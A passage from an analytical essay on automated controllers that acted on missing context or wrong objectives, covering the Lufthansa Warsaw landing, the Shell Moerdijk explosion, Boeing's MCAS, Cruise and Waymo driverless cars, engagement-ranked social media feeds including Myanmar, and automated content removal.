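By the repair test, this looks like missing context. The code did what its designers specified, and the goal of preventing deployment in flight was sound. The designers would probably have released the spoilers if the computers could have detected a landing on one leg. Some evidence of such a landing was available on board, since the recorded height above the ground stayed within two feet of zero throughout the nine seconds. However, an aircraft skimming above the runway would give the same reading, so a rule based on height would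 also make mistakes.

The commission put most of the blame on the crew. They landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots when the limit was 10, even though their instruments displayed the wind, and they could still have abandoned the landing. It put secondary blame on the aircraft's design and on a manual that gave no correction to the landing distance for the extra 20 knots. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override and Lufthansa to add the correction.

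### Shell Moerdijk

On the evening of June 3, 2014, staff at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst, the pellets that speed up the desired reaction. They were warming two reactors by circulating ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. Gas from the second reactor passed through a vessel that separated out the liquid, then went to a flare to be burned. To keep liquid out of the flare, an automatic device closed the gas outlet whenever the vessel was more than 87% full. An operator had a way to release this device.

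The Dutch Safety Board reconstructed the evening of the explosion in *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). The device closed the outlet at 21:47, and the operator reopened it at 22:06, after the liquid level had fallen. It closed again at 22:16. By 22:26 the level was low enough to reopen the outlet again, but the operator never gave the command. Pressure rose slowly to 7.8 bar by 22:45, then quickly exceeded the reactor's bursting pressure, which was at least 93 bar. The first high-pressure alarm came 23 seconds before the reactor exploded at 22:48. The blast injured two workers and threw debris as far as 800 metres.

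The pressure came from a reaction between the ethylbenzene and the catalyst, which Shell had believed impossible. In 1977 the company had heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and found no reaction. *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, from the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI, attributes the accident to later changes in the plant and catalyst that made this result invalid. But the result may have been misleading from the start, because in Shell's laboratory tests after the explosion, even the original catalyst reacted with ethylbenzene at about 100°C.

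The early reactors were full of liquid, which carried heat away. In the reactors that exploded, liquid only trickled over the catalyst pellets, and any pellets that stayed dry could overheat. The new catalyst also contained about 5% chromium(VI), its most reactive ingredient, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% in the original. The supplier's safety data sheet gave the higher figure, but apparently nobody at Shell noticed.

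Wetting the pellets properly required a strong flow of nitrogen to spread the liquid. The design documents specified 475 kg an hour, and Shell calculated after the accident that about 1,700 kg was necessary. The actual flow was about 250 kg. Staff also warmed the first reactor by about 67°C an hour, roughly twice as fast as in the previous restart. Their instructions gave no limit for the nitrogen flow or the heating rate, and neither the operator nor his team leader had ever restarted this unit after a catalyst change.

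The device that closed the outlet responded only to the liquid level, which was in fact too high, and not to pressure. Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, concludes that it operated as designed, with the unintended effect of trapping the gas. Even if engineers had given it a pressure reading, it would still have closed the outlet if its only purpose had remained keeping liquid out of the flare.

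On a broader reading, the designers wanted a safe plant, and a device that also tracked pressure could have served that purpose better. Between 22:16 and 22:26, it would have needed a way to balance the danger of liquid in the flare against the danger of trapped gas. After 22:26, the outlet could safely open because the liquid level was back within limits.

Sources disagree about why it stayed closed. Leveson attributes the missing reset to a failure of the automatic control system and recommends examining its software. But the Dutch Safety Board, in its notes on the system's log, states that the operator had to give the reset, and Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, also describes it as the operator's task. The Board could not establish why he gave the first reset but not the second. Alarms had been sounding throughout his shift as the liquid levels rose and fell,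 which staff expected from earlier restarts.

An open outlet might not have saved the reactor. It would have released gas during the last half hour and might have maintained the nitrogen flow, which the rising pressure eventually stopped. But the reaction produced gas extremely fast in the final two minutes. The relief valves couldn't cope because their designers had planned for a failed hydrogen valve, which would have raised the pressure to only about 35 bar.

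Shell later changed its start-up procedures, according to KIVI. A Dutch court fined the company for the explosion and a separate chemical leak, as Meijer reported in *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine*.

### Boeing's MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on Boeing's 737 MAX that moved the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose when it was already high. MCAS compensated so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors.

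The main variable MCAS used was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the angle appeared too large, with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch, with no limit on repetitions.

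The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, on October 29, 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots raised it more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died.

On March 10, 2019, the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the other sensor read about 15. An airliner that has just taken off can't realistically be flying at 74.5 degrees, but the plane's MCAS flight-control software used the value without checking whether it was plausible. The crash killed 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought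 a bird had probably struck the sensor.

MCAS followed its specification on both flights, and what it was designed to do would have been harmless if the sensor reading had been correct. A bug in the 737 MAX meant that the alert for disagreement between its two sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Fixing the bug would have given the crews and mechanics a useful clue, but MCAS would still have pushed the nose down.

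After regulators grounded the aircraft, Boeing made MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors and switch off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle rose too high, and made sure pilots could always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The comparison let MCAS detect a faulty reading. The other two changes reduced its authority, so they would help even if both sensors gave the same false reading.

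### The Cruise robotaxi

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a report on the crash for the boards of Cruise and General Motors. Cruise made it public on January 25, 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi had detected the pedestrian before the collision but did not keep track of her. Its software then classified the impact as a side collision. It normally responded to minor collisions of that kind by pulling over, so that the car wouldn't block traffic or get hit again. One of the car's cameras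 still had her legs in view, but the software did not identify them as a person's.

A human driver who had seen a pedestrian in front of the car, and had not seen her leave, would probably have reasoned that she might be underneath it. The taxi's software needed a similar record of her, because its sensors gave a poor view of the space under the car. By the repair test, the main cause is missing context, because the designers would surely have wanted the car to stay still if its software had represented a person underneath. The false classification is harder to call a bug, because software that recognises objects always makes some mistakes. ISO 21448 would probably treat this one as insufficient performance.

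Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their collision detection software so that they would stay still after this kind of crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not initially telling the department about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had tried to play a full video of the crash to regulators, sometimes over a faulty connection, but had not mentioned the dragging. The regulators lacked the same information as the taxi's software, that the pedestrian was under the car when it moved, but people at Cruise knew this and could have told them.

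### Waymo in a power cut

A driverless car can also do harm by stopping. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets, some in intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's cars already treated an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day, the company said three days later. But a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm its interpretation of the scene. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

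An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten people answer requests from cars, each taking 30 seconds per request, so that together they handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, waits are short. If requests rise by two-thirds, to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes.

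Having a car ask a person for information it lacks is sensible when cars need help at different times. The power cut left many cars without the same information at once, much as the ferry caused every rental car's anti-theft device to err at the same time. Each car could detect that the light in front of it was out, but it had no information that lights were out across the city, which made a power cut the obvious explanation and a long wait likely.

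As a first remedy, Waymo said it would give its cars specific information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. It also said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. This suggests that the objective was partly at fault too. The rule for when to ask apparently gave too little weight to the resulting delays, which were a small problem when the company had few cars.

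Waymo's stalled cars caused far less harm than Cruise's moving one. Stopping is usually the better choice for a car that has just hit something, but a car stopped in an intersection can block buses and fire engines, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all.

### False readings and missing variables

The five cases divide roughly into those where the controller's model had a false value for a variable and those where the model lacked a relevant variable.

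| Case | Was a reading or classification false? | What the controller did not represent |
|---|---|---|
| Lufthansa 2904 | No, the left leg was not fully compressed | An aircraft running on one leg, and the runway left |
| Shell Moerdijk | No, the liquid level was too high | The pressure of the trapped gas |
| MCAS | Yes, the angle of attack | Disagreement between the two sensors |
| Cruise | Yes, the type of collision | A person under the car |
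| Waymo | No, the traffic lights were out | A power cut across the city, and the queue for advice |

The remedy depends on whether a reading is false or a variable is missing. A second sensor helps against a false reading if the software compares the two and the same fault doesn't affect both. Such a comparison would have helped on both 737 MAX flights. At Moerdijk, where the problem was a missing variable, more level sensors would also have shown that the vessel was too full, and the device would still have closed the outlet. Adding a variable is much harder than adding a sensor, because somebody must first realise that the variable matters.

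A false reading is a borderline case of missing context. MCAS's model could already represent the correct angle of attack, but it was too narrow to represent the possibility that a reading was wrong. Most controllers that rely on a single sensor have the same limitation, because they have a variable for what the sensor measures but none for whether the sensor works.

Some variables are also proxies for others. The aircraft at Warsaw used compression of the landing gear as a proxy for being on the ground, just as the selling algorithm in the Flash Crash used trading volume as a proxy for willing buyers. An accurate measurement can then support a false conclusion. At Warsaw, a fast landing on one leg put the aircraft on the ground without the compression the system required. Checking the sensor would find nothing wrong, so engineers have to work out when the proxy will not match the condition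 it represents.

### Whether the ignorance was the designers'

There is a good argument that people, rather than these controllers, lacked the necessary knowledge. Machines do what people build them to do, and people didn't foresee a landing on one leg of the landing gear or a reaction in a reactor. If so, calling a controller ignorant may distract from the designers and managers who could have known better.

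The accident at Shell's Moerdijk plant supports this view best. Leveson finds that the plant's control system had mostly correct information, although it had too few temperature sensors. She traces the system's poor design mainly to the designers' false belief that pressure could not rise as fast as it did. Shell had evidence against that belief from a similar plant in Nanhai, China, where a runaway reaction in 2010 got hundreds of degrees hotter than the designers' estimate. Shell did not reconsider the safety devices at Moerdijk after that reaction.

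Marion den Hollander, a safety engineer at Shell, explained that the company never included the reaction in its tests for runaway hazards because it considered the liquid inert. An extra sensor would not have led the company to test for it. According to KIVI's *Boom what happened*, one lesson was that design teams must let outsiders help review their experiments.

But designers can have information that their controller lacks. Boeing's engineers knew that sensors fail, and the 737 MAX carried a second sensor that MCAS did not use. The US House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. The company still assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds. Waymo's staff could learn of the power cut from the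 news while their cars were still sending queries about individual traffic lights.

Gaps in designers' knowledge often cause gaps in the information available to a controller, but the two are separate problems. Designers who lack a fact need more testing, outside review and attention to earlier accidents. If they know the fact but the controller lacks it, someone has to connect a sensor, write a rule or send a message.

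A controller can also sometimes respond safely even if its designers missed a relevant fact. At Moerdijk, the designers could have made the controller stop heating if the pressure kept rising while the outlet was closed, without understanding the chemistry. This rule would have needed only the pressure and the valve position, both of which the plant already recorded. The controller would have had about half an hour to act, although by then the reaction might have been producing enough heat to sustain itself.

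## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

The program that ranks a social media feed decides only the order in which people see posts, and each decision is trivial on its own. Its authority is broad because it decides for everyone on the platform, many times a day, without anyone's approval. Its model of the world consists mainly of estimates of what a particular user will do when shown a particular post.

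### How the score works

xAI, the company that develops the Grok language models, has published much of the ranking code for X, formerly Twitter. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes how the system builds a user's "For You" feed. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from strangers that match the user's past behaviour, and removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. For each post that remains, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking it, replying, sharing it, lingering on it or following its author. The post's score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight:

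score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. The system lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, then shows the highest-scoring posts.

In a hypothetical example with invented weights, a reader might see either a useful article about claiming a tax refund or an angry post insulting the party she votes for.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the article | Chance for the angry post |
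|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
| Like | 1 | 10% | 2% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 8% |
| Share | 4 | 3% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **0.42** | **0.91** |

The reader is more likely to click, like and share the article, but the angry post scores more than twice as high, and 0.80 of its 0.91 comes from the chance that she will reply. With the same predictions, the article would rank first if the weight on replies were below 3. A penalty for posts she is likely to mark "not interested" could also put the article first. If there were a 1% chance that she would mark the angry post this way and no chance that she would mark the article, the penalty would have to be worth more than 49 likes.

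The score estimates what a reader will do with a post in the next minute or so. It doesn't account for why she would do it, so a delighted reply counts the same as a furious one. It also leaves out whether the post is true, whether she will be glad to have read it, what happens to the people it insults, and how its reach will affect what its author writes next. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes gives a reason to worry about these omissions, though a real feed never optimises its score as completely as the theorem assumes.

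### What engagement ranking amplifies

A feed may be hostile because of its ranking or because the user follows hostile accounts. To separate these causes, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for the same people. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

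The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Rating | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
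| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more overall than those in a chronological feed, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less. They also felt more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that a pleasant feed brings people back.

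The researchers also used these ratings to build a different feed, picking the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that user had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as on Twitter. A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore be an echo chamber. Choosing the less hostile of two equally welcome tweets seemed to help, sharply reducing hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side.

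These were snapshots of ten tweets, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The pool for the alternative feed was also small, and engagement ranking had already picked half of it. A platform with millions of posts could look for civil ones from the other side.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each user completed a standard survey of 19 values, such as tolerance and tradition, and the researchers measured which values the posts in the users' feeds expressed. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that didn't.

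According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the mismatch between people's values and the posts they engaged with appeared mainly in replies. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and Epstein told 404 Media this might be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are quicker to argue with posts they dislike.

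The study was observational, so it can't establish that the replies shaped the feeds. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave some support for that reading in his response to the study. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke, and that X had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. In July 2026, X multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and Bier said this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. That figure is his own, but he was describing a direct change to the ranking, which the researchers couldn't make.

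On Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds, researchers could intervene themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarises an experiment with 2,000 American partisans over the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds:

- **Engagement.** This feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, in imitation of the large platforms.
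- **Chronological.** This feed put the newest posts first.
- **Diversified extremity.** This feed lowered the rank of people who post constantly and of toxic posts, and raised the rank of constructive ones.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used it saw their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. The diversified feed reduced outrage and toxicity relative to the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement group did.

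Participants' posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly, and Bluesky's users lean left. The study is still better evidence than an audit of a company's feed, because the researchers wrote all three rankers and knew exactly how they differed. It also counts against the idea that people will always resent a calmer feed.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with simulated feeds and 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how normal it was to post moralised and emotional political content. A "bridging" algorithm, designed to favour posts that appeal across political divides, reduced such content but made people underestimate how common some of it was.

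### Effects on political opinions

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily change what they think. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed how much political content the users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

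Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that this experiment only switched the algorithm off. In the summer of 2023, they tested switching X's algorithm both on and off, without the company's involvement. They paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Of these, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

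Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions to the right. Among those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither party allegiance nor dislike of the other party changed detectably.

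Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back. Too little data is unlikely to be the reason, because the group that switched it off was three times as large as the group that switched it on. On the Trump question, the reported figures imply that switching off had an effect between −3.6 and +1.6 points. That excludes a reversal as large as the 5.5-point increase from switching on, although the true increase could have been as small as 0.8 points.

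Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these users would keep seeing the activists' posts after switching to one. If that is right, the Meta experiment measured whether a feed's effects wear off within a few months, and its null result doesn't rule out that the algorithm influenced people years earlier.

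There are other possible explanations. The people on the chronological feed had opted out of X's default feed and may respond to an algorithm differently from people who kept the default. Facebook and X also contain different material. Neither experiment could detect the effect of changing everyone's feed at once, because authors learn to write whatever the algorithm rewards, and the control group reads those authors too.

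Neither experiment found an effect on polarization. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent study in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's feed, and this changed how people felt about the opposing party. Noticeably increasing or reducing such content in a feed can apparently affect polarization. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

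### Myanmar

The platforms' staff and software could read the language of American users' feeds, but they were least able to read the feeds of users in Myanmar. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective.

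Facebook could understand very little of what people in Myanmar were posting. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problematic posts for the company spoke Burmese. Facebook's automatic translation turned a call to kill all "kalars", a slur often used for the Rohingya, into a sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar. Many phones there also stored Burmese text in a non-standard encoding called Zawgyi, which software built for the international standard misread.

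Besides knowing the language, a reader needed to know which villages had recently had violence, which monks had followers who might act on a sermon, and that a rumour of an assault could start a riot, as one did in Mandalay in 2014. Local organisations knew this and repeatedly warned Facebook.

Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had promoted incitement as well as failing to remove it. It cited an internal company document that traced over 70% of the views of a video by Ashin Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, to a feature that suggests what to watch next.

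How much the ranking contributed to the violence is still uncertain. Much of Amnesty's evidence about the algorithms comes from leaked documents that concern later years or Facebook as a whole, and the UN mission regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech for Myanmar. Soldiers committed the killings, and the army ran its own propaganda. In August 2018, Facebook removed military-linked accounts and pages with almost 12 million followers, many of whom would have seen their posts even in a feed sorted by date.

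### Whether X's ranker reads posts

Software can now read Burmese, and most other languages, far better than Facebook's translator did in 2017. But X's current ranker processes a sequence of the user's past interactions rather than text. xAI calls it a "Grok-based transformer", but a transformer is a general design for processing sequences, which language models such as Grok use to process pieces of text.

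xAI's *Phoenix*, the documentation for the ranker, lists the model's inputs as codes for the user, earlier posts and their authors, what the user did with each of those posts, and the candidate posts and their authors. The list does not include the text of the posts. From these codes the model can learn that people who reply to one author tend to reply to another, but it has no representation of what either author writes about. The software engineer Ludovico Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, also concluded from the code that X released in May that the ranker "has no idea what a post is 'about'". *x-algo*, a project that analyses the code to help people gain followers, reaches the same conclusion.

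X uses language models to read posts in a separate service called Grox, which looks for spam and rule violations, sorts posts into categories and transcribes the speech in videos. In the May code, as Bessi describes it, Grox's labels could keep a post out of a feed or away from an advertisement, but they did not give the ranker any information about what the post meant.

The separation has since become less clear. In August 2026, X released a much larger body of code that included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. By late 2026, a Grok-based check was labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, a commentator who follows each release. When X builds a feed, it now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts. X says in its description of the reply label that predicted replies will not count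 towards the post's score. The code that would do this isn't public, so Mick could not confirm that it was running, though he expects it is.

The weights he lists include a large penalty for annoying people, with a predicted "not interested" cancelling out 78.7 likes. In the invented example, the article would rank above the angry post once the reader's chance of pressing "not interested" on the post exceeded about 0.6%. People who enjoy a fight may seldom press the button, so the post would still rank higher for them.

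### Would a better-informed ranker do less harm?

Suppose X's ranker understood every post perfectly but still maximised the same score. In the example, the angry post had an 8% chance of a reply. That could be an average across 100 readers, of whom 20 have a 36% chance of replying and 80 have a 1% chance. A ranker that can't distinguish the two groups shows the post to all 100. A ranker that can will show it to the 20, for whom it scores 3.71, and show the article to the other 80, for whom the angry post scores only 0.21. As a result, 80 of the 100 readers no longer see the angry post, but it still gets nine-tenths of the angry replies.

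Suppose a second post enrages 2 readers in 100. Those 2 again have a 36% chance of replying, and the other 98 have a 1% chance. The average is 1.7%, which gives a score of 0.28, so the uninformed ranker shows the post to nobody. The informed ranker shows it to the 2 readers it enrages. If there are fifty such posts, each enraging a different pair of readers, the informed ranker shows every reader one of them.

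Better information can't lower the best expected score a ranker can reach, because the ranker could always rank posts without it. Where anger is the easiest way to get replies, a better-informed ranker will therefore tend to find more posts that provoke it. X's ranker can already find some of them by learning which authors provoke which users. Reading the text would help it most with new posts and unfamiliar authors, where it has little behaviour to learn from.

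Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), an article about the study by Epstein and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that a feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. The study doesn't quite establish that, since it observed one algorithm over two months and did not compare algorithms of differing ability. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, so the case that a better algorithm does more harm rests mostly on reasoning about how maximising works.

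Maximising engagement over a longer period might do less harm. If a ranker could predict that a reader would tire of quarrelling and delete the app next year, it would maximise engagement by showing her fewer quarrels. The Bluesky participants' greater enjoyment of the diversified feed hints at this. But over the seven weeks of the X experiment, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were less likely to cut back on X than people who stayed on the chronological one. And some harms never reduce engagement, such as those to Rohingya villagers who have no phone and so can't stop using Facebook.

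Changing the ranker's objective without changing what it knows has worked better. According to Bier, giving one prediction a new weight removed most of the ragebait. Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' own ratings, and it was calmer even though no software had analysed the tweets. By the repair test, the main fault in the American cases is a wrong objective. The platforms could predict replies well enough, but they chose to treat a reply as a sign that the user wanted more.

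Understanding is still useful, because an objective can only reward or penalise what the system can detect. The Bluesky researchers needed software to recognise toxic and constructive posts before they could rank by either. X can cancel the points for reply-bait only after identifying it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used language models to label the values that posts express, then ranked feeds by the values each user had chosen, and users could recognise the resulting feeds as theirs. The same labels would have helped an engagement ranker predict which values would provoke each user to argue.

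In Myanmar, a ranker that maximised engagement would have had no basis for demoting a popular sermon that incited violence, even if it had interpreted Burmese and the conflict perfectly. Adding a penalty for incitement would have done little while the software could misinterpret a call for murder as a remark about rainbows. Facebook needed to change what the ranker maximised and also improve how its software interpreted Burmese. Missing context was therefore part of the cause in Myanmar in a way that it isn't for an American user quarrelling about a senator. Facebook could also have taken the cruder step of no longer recommending posts from strangers and sorting the rest by date, which required no Burmese, but the army's pages would still have reached their followers.

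## Automated removal of content that depends on context

A ranker that misjudges a post shows it to too many or too few people, but an enforcement system can delete the post, close its author's account, or trigger a report that reaches the police. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. No staff could read that much, so software does most of the searching and often makes the enforcement decision too.

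### How automatic enforcement works

Before platforms began using language models as moderators, their software found forbidden content in two main ways. The first, matching, compares each upload with a database of files that people have already confirmed as forbidden. The software reduces the upload to a short code, called a fingerprint, and looks for it in the database. Resizing a picture leaves its fingerprint nearly the same. Matching rarely flags an innocent picture, but it can't find a forbidden one that isn't already in the database.

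The campaign groups EFF, Syrian Archive and Witness describe how a company might build a classifier to recognise extremism. The company collects many videos that it defines as extremist, such as those of the Islamic State group (ISIS), and trains a learning algorithm on them. The resulting classifier scores each new upload by how closely it resembles those examples, and the platform acts on any score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts.

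The penalty can also be automatic. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes two routes to a permanent ban in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Ordinarily, violations earn strikes that expire after a year, and Meta closes an account that collects enough. For the gravest violations, such as child sexual exploitation, a single post is enough. Instagram has few penalties short of a permanent ban. Meta can temporarily stop an account from broadcasting live, which matters only to people with more than 1,000 followers, but it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules.

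### One file, two verdicts

Whether a file breaks a rule can depend on who posts it, why and to whom. A group that films an execution may use the video to recruit members, and the same video may help a court convict the killers.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people upload the same execution video, 800 to praise the killers and 200 to document the crime. A classifier that receives only the footage must give every copy the same score, and the most accurate score is 0.8, the share of copies posted as praise. With a removal threshold of 0.7, the platform deletes all 1,000 copies, including the 200 posted as documentation, while a threshold of 0.9 leaves up the 800 posted as praise.

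The fact that would determine whether a post should be removed may be missing from the post, in which case somebody has to get it from elsewhere. It may be in a part of the post that the software doesn't process, such as a caption. Or the policy may ignore it, so that reading it wouldn't change the decision. By the repair test, the first two cases are missing context, and the third is closer to a wrong objective.

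### Syrian war videos on YouTube

In the summer of 2017, YouTube introduced a machine-learning system to flag extremist videos. At the time, the site hosted about 4 million videos related to Syria, uploaded since the war began in 2011. Within a few days, some 900 Syria-related channels disappeared, according to the Benton Institute's *Erasing History*.

Many of the people whose videos were removed opposed the violence they showed. VOX-Pol's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* describes groups that existed to counter the Syrian government's propaganda and to catalogue extremist material as evidence. Such videos can matter in court. EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools* recounts that the International Criminal Court used footage of war crimes in Libya, found on social media by the Syrian Archive, to support an arrest warrant. YouTube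 also took down videos that the American journalist Alexa O'Brien had posted from the evidence in the trial of the whistleblower Chelsea Manning. Middle East Eye reported that she then had two strikes and risked losing her account.

An archive's copy of an ISIS video can be identical to the original, so the footage often doesn't show the uploader's purpose. But a channel's name, descriptions and earlier uploads could make the purpose fairly clear, and YouTube stored all of these. If its classifier judged mainly the footage, that information went unused. The policy seems to have been less at fault than the classifier, because YouTube treated the removals as mistakes under its existing rules. "Sometimes we make the wrong call", a spokesperson said in ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*, adding that the company acted quickly to reinstate videos once it learned of an error.

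By 2021, the Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, which Rudaw reported was only a fraction of those deleted. Someone had to notice each removal and ask for the video back, which activists who had been killed or imprisoned could not do.

### Breast cancer symptoms on Instagram

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, as part of an annual awareness campaign. Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity flagged the image, and Facebook (now Meta) removed it automatically.

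Facebook's rules on nudity made an exception for breast cancer awareness. Its software nonetheless removed an image that carried the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese, which the software failed to recognise, according to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

The classifier correctly detected nudity in the image. However, the rule prohibited nudity only when the image had no health purpose, which the classifier could not assess. Someone had nevertheless configured the system to apply the penalty automatically whenever the classifier detected nudity.

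The policy was also part of the problem. Facebook told the user that she had violated Instagram's separate guidelines, which made exceptions for mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention breast cancer awareness. A system that followed those guidelines exactly would have removed the post even if it had read every word. Monteiro, Martins and colleagues (2021), in *InternetLab's comment on Oversight Board case 2020-004-IG-UA*, put more of the blame on the main policy, which removes nudity by default and allows few exceptions. They think a system that could read Portuguese better would still remove too much.

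Whether a person or a program removed the post affects what remedy is needed, because a classifier that can't read a label will repeat the error wherever similar images appear. Facebook argued that this distinction shouldn't matter to the Board.

### Medical photographs on Google

In February 2021, Google disabled the account of a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, who had photographed his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reported that police then investigated him for nearly ten months. The digital rights group EFF reported that a father in Houston had a similar experience and that police cleared both men.

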